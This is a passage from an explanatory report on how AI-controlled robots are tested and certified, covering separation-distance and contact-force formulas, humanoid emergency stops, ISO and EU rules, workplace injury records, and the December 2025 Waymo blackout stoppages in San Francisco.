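v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − A)) − a·T_r − v_h

With the values above, a is about 3.3 metres per second squared. The robot may move at 1.0 metres per second when the person is 1.19 metres away and at 0.52 metres per second when the person is 0.80 metres away. It must have stopped by the time the person is 0.46 metres away.

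This flexibility saves time in a factory. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a stop zone made of spheres around the parts of the arm. The spheres grow when the arm speeds up and shrink when it slows down, and the software recalculates them every tenth of a second. Total production time was 11% longer than it would have been with no safety interventions.

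### When the assumptions are wrong

The formula's result depends on the values put into it, and the person's speed is the hardest to know. For an experiment in a small workspace, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed that people would approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second. With the paper's other values, and assuming the robot brakes at a constant rate, the formula gives a separation distance of about 0.35 metres. ISO 13855, a standard on where to put protective equipment, assumes 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand. At 2.0 metres per second, the same robot would need a distance of about 0.63 metres.

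A person can also speed up while approaching the robot. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the usual method assumes constant speed. Its own method assumes constant acceleration and predicts the smallest distance between the person and the robot over the whole time the robot takes to stop. This covers somebody who breaks into a run, but perhaps not somebody who trips and falls towards the robot.

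Heat, heavier loads, worn brakes and dirty sensors also affect the distance a robot needs between itself and a person, as *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) shows with a worked example. Weaker braking adds 0.70 metres, a reaction time 60 milliseconds longer adds 0.156 metres, and greater uncertainty about the person's position adds 0.10 metres. Together they raise the required distance from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres. A person standing two metres away would now be 0.86 metres too close, though the same distance was enough when the robot was new. A stopping test at installation is therefore weak evidence that a robot will still stop in time after three years of work.

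### Measuring how long the robot takes to stop

Part 1 of ISO 10218 has an annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Testers stop the robot at 33%, 66% and 100% of its maximum speed, load and reach, in up to 27 combinations. In the 2025 edition, these measurements are compulsory only for robots without a built-in safety function that limits stopping time or distance. Hartmann and colleagues describe the annex as no longer needed for robots with such a function, so the evidence on stopping depends on how well the manufacturer has validated it.

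The mechanical stop is only part of the delay. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Siemens divided the whole delay into steps. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid pick up and put down a small cube in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it, guarded the open side. When something broke a beam, a safety controller outside the cell sent the robot a stop command by radio.

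| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Signal reaches the safety controller | 4–10 |
| Controller processes it | 15–40 |
| Radio message, normally | 30–39 |
| Radio message, at most before the robot stops by itself | 192 |
| Robot receives and handles the message | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 300–1,000 |

Some of these figures come from data sheets or settings. For the rest, Ding and colleagues planned to combine the controller's timestamps, the robot's logs and high-speed video on a shared clock.

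The reported worst case of about 1.1 seconds evidently includes the normal radio delay of 39 milliseconds. With the 192 milliseconds that the system permits, it would be about 1.27 seconds, and a person moving at 1.6 metres per second would cover another quarter of a metre.

Even in 1.1 seconds, a walking person covers nearly 1.8 metres, more than the length of the cell's shorter side. The light curtain would therefore have to stand well outside the cell, or the robot would have to stay away from the open side. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so its speed has to be added to the person's. Ding and colleagues handle this by fixing the points the robot walks between and limiting its speed.

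### Measuring the force of a contact

If contact is allowed, testers have to know how much force a person can tolerate. ISO/TS 15066 set separate limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body and for two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot hits somebody who can move away, and in quasi-static contact, it traps a body part against something. The force limits for the chest are 280 newtons for transient contact and 140 newtons for quasi-static contact.

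*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* describes how a contact limit becomes a speed limit. The method treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. In a collision, the energy of the impact compresses the spring:

½μv² = F²/(2k), so v_max = F_max/√(μk)

where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For the chest, the 2016 specification uses a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may then hit it at up to 0.63 metres per second. If the arm's effective mass is 20 kilograms, the limit falls to 0.48.

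These are estimates, so testers also measure real contacts. They drive the robot into an instrument with a spring and a soft cover that imitate the chosen part of the body. A sensor records the force, and a pressure-sensitive film shows whether a sharp edge concentrated it on a small area. Testers usually compare the peak force in the first half second with the limit for a blow, and the force remaining afterward with the limit for trapping. An arm that keeps pushing can pass the first comparison and fail the second.

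Some of the simulator thresholds are higher than these limits. SafeVLA-Bench counts a contact as a violation only above 200 newtons, which would be too lenient for a chest trapped against a table. Joy's threshold of 3,000 newtons is more than ten times the limit for a blow to the chest.

A conventional robot follows a programmed path, so testers can choose the most dangerous points on it and measure there. A learned policy may take a different path each time, and its usual movements don't guarantee how it will move in future. It therefore seems better to test at the highest speed and force the safety controller permits, with the arm in the posture that gives it the greatest effective mass.

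The standard allows the safety functions of Class I robots to be less reliable than those of Class II robots. A robot is in Class I if its moving part weighs no more than 10 kilograms, it produces no more than 50 newtons of force, and it moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second. Nearly every arm of useful size is in Class II.

### Why a balancing robot can't simply be switched off

Standards for electrical equipment divide stops into three categories:

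- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brakes the machine under power and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop is simple and reliable for a robot arm with brakes on its joints. Ding and colleagues give the example of a standard Siemens emergency stop, in which two switches called contactors disconnect the power. The whole chain, from the button to the contactors, has a calculated rate of about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours.

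A two-legged robot with its power cut behaves like a pole standing on end. If its joints stayed rigid, a small lean θ₀ would grow as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/L))

where g is the acceleration of gravity and L the height of the robot's centre of mass. With L at 0.7 metres, a lean of one degree becomes about 21 degrees within a second. Without brakes, the knees also fold. A humanoid that falls on somebody may do more harm than it would have by continuing to walk.

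The robot therefore needs power and a running balance program to stop safely, whereas a conventional machine stays safe after losing power. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. A standing humanoid is safe only while its software, sensors and motors keep working, and nobody has calculated a failure rate for these parts of the G1.

Stopping a walking robot faster isn't always safer, because a robot in the middle of a step has to put its foot down before it can stand still. In a simple model, the foot has to land v√(L/g) ahead of the centre of mass, which is about 27 centimetres for a robot walking at 1 metre per second with L at 0.7 metres. If the robot freezes before the foot gets there, it falls forward. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that the separation distance has to allow for the stopping time at the worst moment of a step.

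They tested radio link failure by switching off the access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging a network cable and stopping the safety controller, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. That is encouraging, but a robot that falls in 22% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of passing all 12 trials. The longest stop also exceeded the 1.1 seconds they use as the worst case. They have yet to report results for stopping distance and false alarms.

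Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to category 1, but category 2 looks like the better match because the power stays on while the robot stands. An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1. A humanoid could meet that requirement by moving into a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling, before cutting the power.

### A draft standard and a robot that sits down

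No published ISO standard covers legged or wheeled factory robots that need active control to stay upright. In its proposal for one, ISO 25785-1, ISO explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces. The new standard was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a catalogue page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. By June 2026, ISO had sent it out for comment as a committee draft, which is several stages from publication. Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists a planned European version.

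The draft covers workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. A second part, on integration, is planned. ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots, but it excludes balancing robots. In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, and ANSI, the national standards body, lists a 2026 part on the duties of companies that use them.

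In China, a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid and embodied-AI standards in early 2026. The framework organises the standards to be written, including those on safety, but is not itself a test for robots.

Manufacturers are already developing their own safety systems while ISO 25785-1 is being written. Agility Robotics, an American company helping to write the standard, describes the history of its humanoid Digit in *Built for the Real World*. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard, because Digit fell over if communication with the controller failed. Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes as keeping the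 motors powered until the robot has slowed down smoothly. Even then, every Digit at a customer's site worked behind barriers.

Agility designed Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026, to work near people without barriers. The company says the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when somebody comes around a corner. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot gives visual and audible signals before it moves, but that legged robots are still less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones.

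Sitting down is a sensible response for a robot of this kind, because a seated robot has less far to fall and may be able to lose power without falling at all. But the movement takes time, and the knees and hips sweep through space where a person may be standing. A useful test would measure how long the robot takes to sit from the worst moment of a step, how much room it needs, and how often it fails to detect a person who is crouching or half hidden. It should also count false alarms, because workers may look for ways to bypass the safeguard if the robot sits down every time a cart goes past. The company's account includes none of these figures.

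Digit 5 is meant to protect people by keeping a safe distance from them rather than by touching them gently, so it has to detect them reliably. It does this with AI running on an NVIDIA computer. NVIDIA names the standards that Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity are to meet before "final third-party certification".

### Faults, tampering and foreseeable misuse

The standards and laws differ in which causes of trouble they cover.

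| Rule | Applies to | Faults | Tampering | Foreseeable misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | Sets reliability levels for safety functions | Requires a threat assessment | Included in the risk assessment |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles, including robotaxis | Left to ISO 26262 | Left to ISO/SAE 21434 | Covered |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots | Covered, as are wrong autonomous decisions | No separate tests | Covered, as are people who don't notice the robot |
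| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines placed on the EU market from 20 January 2027 | Must not lead to a hazardous situation | Covers foreseeable malicious attempts | Included in the risk assessment |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Requires resilience to errors and faults | Names poisoned data and adversarial inputs | Left to Article 9 |

ISO 10218 now has a section on cybersecurity, which the 2011 edition did not cover. Manufacturers must assess threats and, if a threat could affect safety, add measures such as user authentication and encrypted communication. They must also guard against late or corrupted safety messages. A power failure must leave the arm in a safe position, which rules out the collapse that Nguyen and colleagues saw when they cut all control to a simulated shoulder.

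ISO 21448 covers harm that vehicles cause when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Testing is meant to reduce the known hazardous situations and uncover the unknown ones, but nobody can count how many remain undiscovered.

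The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazard. Machines must also keep evidence of authorised and unauthorised changes to safety-related software. In fault-injection terms, a manufacturer has to show how its robot responds to forged sensor messages as well as sensor failures.

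Meeting ISO 10218 doesn't automatically satisfy the law. A table in the European version of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) links the standard's clauses to legal requirements on subjects such as reliable controls, power failure and loss of stability. Hartmann and colleagues note that the table refers to the old Directive. A manufacturer that relies on the table from January 2027 will have to check separately that it has met the new requirements on tampering.

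Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It covers errors that arise when a system interacts with people, and attacks that poison its training data or mislead it with crafted inputs. Adversarial patches and hidden trigger words are both attacks of this kind. But the article requires only an "appropriate" level of each and sets no pass mark, such as a minimum success rate with a patch in view.

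These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Most robots would fall in the second group, if either. A robot's AI is generally high-risk if it serves as a safety component and product law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act and product law overlap here, so manufacturers must check which one imposes each duty.

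None of these rules requires the tests described in the previous sections. A manufacturer could cover faults with fault injection, tampering with attack trials, and misuse with experiments on untrained people. It could also submit a file with much less evidence, and whether that would be accepted depends largely on the assessor.

### What a certificate shows about a policy that can change

A certificate is strong evidence about safety functions that don't depend on the policy. If a light curtain, a safety controller and two contactors can stop an arm whatever the policy commands, the certificate remains good evidence after a policy update, provided the new policy can't raise the speed limit or bypass the controller. This is the main argument for using ordinary safety equipment with a learned policy.

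Such a certificate doesn't cover what the policy does within its limits. An arm that stops whenever someone approaches may still put a metal bowl in the microwave or push a glass off the table.

The reliability figures behind a certificate come mostly from data on components and how engineers have connected them, not from watching the finished robot. ISO 10218 generally requires performance level d for Class II robots, which means fewer than one dangerous failure of a safety function per million hours. According to Claims Journal, Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers. Even if their safety functions had never failed dangerously in that time, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 22,000 hours. For contactors, engineers can make up for the shortage of robot hours with decades of data on how often the parts wear out.

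They can't do the same for a neural network that detects people. It doesn't wear out, but it may miss a person in a dark coat every time the lighting is the same, so its hourly failure rate depends on how often such scenes occur in use. Classifying what has entered the workspace adds another risk. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* points out that vehicles and other robots also enter. A robot that slows down only for people wastes less time, but a single wrong label can leave a person unprotected.

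Agility Robotics proposes measuring how well AI models used in safety functions perform and where they fail, and continuing to monitor them after the robot is delivered because conditions can change. Both measures are reasonable, but the robot has often already come too close to a person by the time monitoring shows that the model missed them.

Under the AI Act, an update also requires a new assessment if it counts as a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". That wording fits a model that learns on the job better than one whose fixed weights the manufacturer replaces every few months, although replacing the weights may change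 the robot's behaviour more.

How much a manufacturer should retest after an update depends on what the update can affect. A new grasping policy behind independent safety equipment may need only a check that the equipment still works. A new person detector needs new trials with people or dummies, including in scenes the old version handled well, because retraining can make the detector worse at them. If an update changes how a humanoid balances, the manufacturer has to measure the robot's stopping time again, since the old separation distance may now be too short.

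## Records from deployed robots: injuries and stalled fleets

Robots in factories and on public roads have passed whatever tests their makers and regulators required, so records of their accidents can show what those tests missed. Workplace records mostly concern conventional industrial robots, which repeat programmed movements. Some of the most detailed records of AI-controlled machines concern robotaxis that stopped in traffic in large numbers.

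### Robots that move when people think they won't

*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (Zuo et al., 2025) sorted 303 reports of workplace accidents involving people and robots into seven patterns. Unexpected activation accounted for over 60% of the accidents. Sensor and signal errors became more frequent in the later years.

An earlier study by the same research group, *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), examined 262 accident reports for human errors and robot errors that occurred together. In the most common pair, a worker entered the robot's cell without locking out the power, and the robot had no way to detect the worker and stop. Locking out means switching the machine off and securing the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. Workers had often misjudged whether the robot was active. This is an easy mistake to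 make, because a robot waiting for a signal can look just like one that is off.

This can happen without anything breaking, so injecting faults into the robot's cameras or joints would probably not reveal the problem. A tester could find it by putting a dummy in the cell and sending the robot its next start signal. Guo and colleagues count a missing protective stop as a "robot error" because they include departures from ISO standards as well as malfunctions, so their results are not a count of broken robots.

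The 60% figure also depends on which accidents have detailed reports. Guo and colleagues took 200 of their 262 cases from one earlier study, 54 from the database of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and 8 from a Google search. They kept only reports with enough detail to analyse, and investigators tend to write such detailed reports about serious accidents. If the 303 reports came from similar sources, unexpected activation may be less common among the minor injuries that nobody investigated.

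### How the reporting rules shape the results

Two American studies show how much injury reporting rules can affect the results. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses OSHA's severe injury reports, while *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims.

| | Severe injury reports | Ohio insurance claims |
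|---|---|---|
| Period | 2015–2022 | 2001–2020 |
| Cases involving robots | 77 accidents | 1,076 claims |
| Reason for the record | Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | A worker claimed for an injury or illness |
| Most common injuries | Finger amputations and fractures | Open wounds and bruises |

Of the 77 severe accidents, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues conclude that workplaces need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. A sensor that recognises a standing person may miss a hand reaching into a gripper.

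Amputation is one of the three outcomes that put a non-fatal injury into this record (AIHA, *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024*, 2026), so the large number of amputations doesn't mean that robots usually cut off fingers. In Ohio, where minor injuries also count, fewer than five of the 1,076 claims had a diagnosis of amputation.

The Ohio researchers found 2,399 possible claims by searching for words such as "robot" and "cobot". Three reviewers read each claim and kept those that involved a robot. About 58% of these injuries came from contact with an object or equipment. Another 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a machine, and 11% came from slips, trips and falls. A robot can therefore cause injuries without touching anyone, and contact tests will miss these.

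Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the claims as involving collaborative robots. That seems too high for a record that starts in 2001, years before robots designed to work beside people became common. Their definition covers uses such as assembly and welding, so it probably includes many ordinary robots. The figure is therefore poor evidence that modern collaborative robots are especially dangerous.

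A few severe injuries also make up much of the total harm. The claims cost $8.3 million, and six workers who could never work again accounted for 49% of that. A simple injury count would not show this, because it gives a bruise and a permanent disability the same weight.

### Hours, near misses and homes

To compare risks, researchers need

injury rate = number of injuries ÷ hours of exposure

where exposure is the time that people spend near robots. From 2001 to 2020, robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51%. If the hours of exposure doubled over that time, the injury rate fell by about 75%. If the hours fell by three quarters, the rate doubled. Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate because they lacked reliable counts even of employees.

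They suggest that better safety standards may have contributed to the decline. This is plausible, especially since robots became much more common worldwide, but the claims data can't confirm it. Most very large employers, which may include some of the heaviest users of robots, insure themselves and are missing from the data. Workers also don't always file a claim, sometimes because they fear retaliation.

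The Ohio claims are also too brief, with one to three sentences each about what happened. In 55% of cases the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was behind a fence, and in 33% they couldn't tell whether it had power. Such a record isn't enough to determine whether a sensor froze or a worker made a mistake. Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed accounts, and Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number. For a robot running a learned policy, the software version would matter just as much.

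Injury records also leave out near misses, events that could have hurt somebody but did not. If a robot arm narrowly misses a worker's head, nobody files a claim. Testers could learn from these events much as a search program learns from the miss distance.

Records for surgical robots are better than factory injury records in that they include malfunctions that hurt nobody. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013, which included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 patient injuries and 144 deaths. With more than 1.75 million procedures in that period, there were about eight reported deaths per 100,000, though a report doesn't establish that the robot caused the death.

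There is much less information on robots in homes and public places. Winfield and colleagues knew of one accident, in which a security robot bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall, and only because the national press had reported it. A family whose robot spills boiling water has no employer to report the accident and may never tell the manufacturer. The absence of these robots from OSHA's records is therefore not evidence that they are safe.

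### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage.

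Sometimes, however, a car sent remote assistance staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. This timeline combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the start of the outage from Smart Cities Dive, and the mayor's messages from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

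| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The power company records the start of a major outage |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline, and Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
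| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo then delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | A fire call comes in near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of the fire crews |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

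Suspending the service stopped new rides, but cars already on the streets still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot through the traffic. The city's dispatchers kept calling Waymo until about 8 pm.

### Counting the stoppages

Waymo recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. California defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. In the other 60 or so, staff or emergency workers moved the car manually, including some cases in which it had parked out of the way of traffic.

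Each stoppage is counted separately, so one car can account for several. A San Francisco Standard article, reposted by Gaslamp, put Waymo's whole city fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars. Waymo counted 829 that spent some time in the affected area, which makes an average of 1.9 stoppages per car. A Waymo spokesperson's figures, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, also indicate that some cars stopped more than once. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, nevertheless described "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled.

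The ratio of stoppages to crossings (1,593 to 7,000, or 23%) also doesn't measure the share of crossings that failed. Some stoppages happened away from dark signals, for instance behind another stationary vehicle, and a car that waited three minutes for an answer before crossing could count as both a stoppage and a successful crossing. Waymo adds that some of the cars might have been able to proceed without the help they received.

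The more serious gap is that the count doesn't show how long each stoppage lasted. A two-minute wait and a 50-minute roadblock each count as one, although only the second is likely to keep an ambulance from a patient. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. In January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, the company also withheld the number of stoppages, citing trade secrets, but released it three weeks later.

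The city's records are less complete than Waymo's log. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, found 42 separate incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The 42 incidents amount to about one for every 38 stoppages in Waymo's log. SFMTA warns that its records undercount the problem because emergency staff put their normal duties before paperwork. Seven of the incidents blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late.

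The two accounts also differ on how often emergency workers moved the cars. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while SFMTA found at least four incidents in which the workers recorded moving one. Waymo and SFMTA may have used different definitions, or Waymo's log may have missed some incidents.

Crash statistics would miss most of this. Waymo told the hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. Even if that figure is right, it excludes cars that block an ambulance without crashing, and any harm to the patient appears in a different record, if at all.

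### Waymo, the city and Philip Koopman

Waymo attributes the jam mainly to the unusual size of the outage. Its filing reports no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' confirmation requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and the blog post says the check had worked well in smaller outages.

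*Saturation* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, describes this as a system running out of a resource that nobody had noticed was scarce. A company can rent more computers within minutes, but hiring and training more remote staff takes longer. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It isn't clear how many were working that evening or how many cities they were covering.

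Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) had suspected that the blackout cut the phone network, leaving the cars unable to reach staff. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that the company might have been sorting requests badly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account supports a capacity shortage but doesn't rule out poor sorting as well. At the hearing, the company said it had since created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

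The city disputes when the trouble began. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs its emergency management department, told the hearing that problems with the cars started almost immediately. Firefighters moved the car near the substation more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests that Waymo describes, so the 5 pm backlog can't have caused that case.

SFMTA's main complaint is about the hotline that emergency workers use when a car is in their way. Dispatchers made 31 calls totalling two hours and 36 minutes, mostly spent on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

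Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as problems appeared. He also asked what would happen in an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake.

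In the Mass Transit article, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and said the cars could have avoided the jams if the company had let them proceed without confirmation. That may be true at many dark signals, but letting the cars proceed would also have removed a check at the few that were dangerous. The record doesn't show how often staff told a car to wait.

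Koopman's strongest criticism is about preparation. California has frequent power cuts, and Waymo could have calculated beforehand how many requests a large one would produce. His point about timing depends on whose timeline is correct, because a prompt suspension would have come at about 5 pm on Waymo's timeline and before 3 pm on the city's. Waymo's representatives told the hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

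I would put less weight on the distinction between software and management, because the rule that made the cars ask for help was part of the software. Waymo has since changed both. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and they can mark an area as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying cars in such an area no longer need to ask about dark signals. These changes should help in the next blackout, but they do little for a crowd, a flood or an earthquake that leaves the traffic lights working.

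### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Some had passengers inside for up to two hours. The authorities froze permits after the incident and have since lifted the freeze.

A software error, a failed server, a lost connection or an attack could each stop the same number of cars, and each would need a different repair. An investigator would want to know whether all the cars stopped within seconds of each other, which would suggest a fault in a shared system, or whether the first few blocked the rest. The end of the permit freeze doesn't show which happened, because a regulator can lift a restriction without publishing its evidence.

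A passenger in a stopped robotaxi has to decide whether to stay inside or get out among moving traffic. Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their seatbelts on, but lets them leave if they judge it best. A test of a stalled fleet should therefore include untrained passengers and measure how long they wait for the company to answer.

### Out of power on the Fourth of July

San Francisco had another jam on 4 July 2026, when large crowds gathered for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. More than 30 blocked the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

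Some cars then ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo said extreme congestion had left the cars idling until their batteries were empty, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents* (2026). None of these reports gives the number of cars that lost power.

A stationary electric car uses no energy to move, but its computers, sensors and air conditioning still need power. If E is the energy left in the battery and P the power these systems draw, the car lasts for

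t = E/P

Suppose a car has 6 kilowatt-hours left and draws 2 kilowatts, which gives it three hours. It can normally leave for a charger well before then, but not in gridlock. Once it stops, it becomes another obstacle for the cars behind, which are running down their own batteries.

Waymo also blamed unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). In a letter to the state quoted by KQED, the mayor wrote that the cars were struggling with the crowds even before the fireworks and eventually brought traffic to a standstill. Both accounts could be right, because a jam can strand robotaxis, which then make the jam worse. Working out how much the cars contributed would require the time and place of every stop and a record of the traffic around it.

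A company could repeatedly test a single machine with a low battery, as in Butter-Bench, and still have no plan for dozens of cars running out of charge behind the same roadblock.

### Why testing one car isn't enough

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several parts of a system fail together. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any evening. The table compares a fleet whose cars fail independently with one whose cars only fail all at once, from a shared cause.

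| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular car gets stuck | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average number stuck per evening | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All 800 stuck at once | Practically never | About once every three years |

Tests of one car would give the same result for both fleets. So would a report of the average number of stuck cars, if it covered enough evenings. The difference is in how widely the number varies:

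variance = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of cars, p the chance that each gets stuck, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0, the standard deviation is 0.9 cars. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to 5.7, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 25. Testing a single car can estimate p but gives no information about ρ.

Real fleets fall in between. Their cars run the same software, rely on the same remote staff and drive on the same streets. In December they also encountered the same unusual condition within a few hours of each other. Smith points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

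Backups can fail together. Suppose remote assistance, the emergency hotline and retrieval crews each fail to help a stuck car one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But during the San Francisco outage, the surge in requests slowed both remote assistance and the hotline, as Waymo acknowledged at the hearing, and a retrieval crew has to drive through the same traffic. The outage also affected some of Waymo's own sites, where cars might have gone to get off the road.

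More driving doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The 7,000 crossings on 20 December all took place during one blackout, so they count as a single trial of how the fleet copes with blackouts, much as thousands of robot trials in one kitchen test only one kitchen. If a company had handled three earlier outages without trouble, the chance of trouble in the next one could still be as high as 63%, by the formula for a clean record. That figure assumes the outages were alike, but the earlier ones in San Francisco were smaller.

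A fleet test has to put load on the systems that all the cars share. A company could simulate help requests from hundreds of cars at once and send them to real staff, then add a failed phone network or a blocked depot. The useful measurements would be the longest wait, the number of cars stopped in traffic lanes and the time it takes to clear a route for an ambulance. SFMTA has asked California to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road.

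Test results can stop applying when a fleet grows. Entrepreneur reports that Waymo's fleet has quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars across 15 metropolitan areas. If the same remote staff serve every area, a disaster in one city could leave cars waiting for help in another where the traffic lights still work.

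## Designs for graceful failure and the evidence for them

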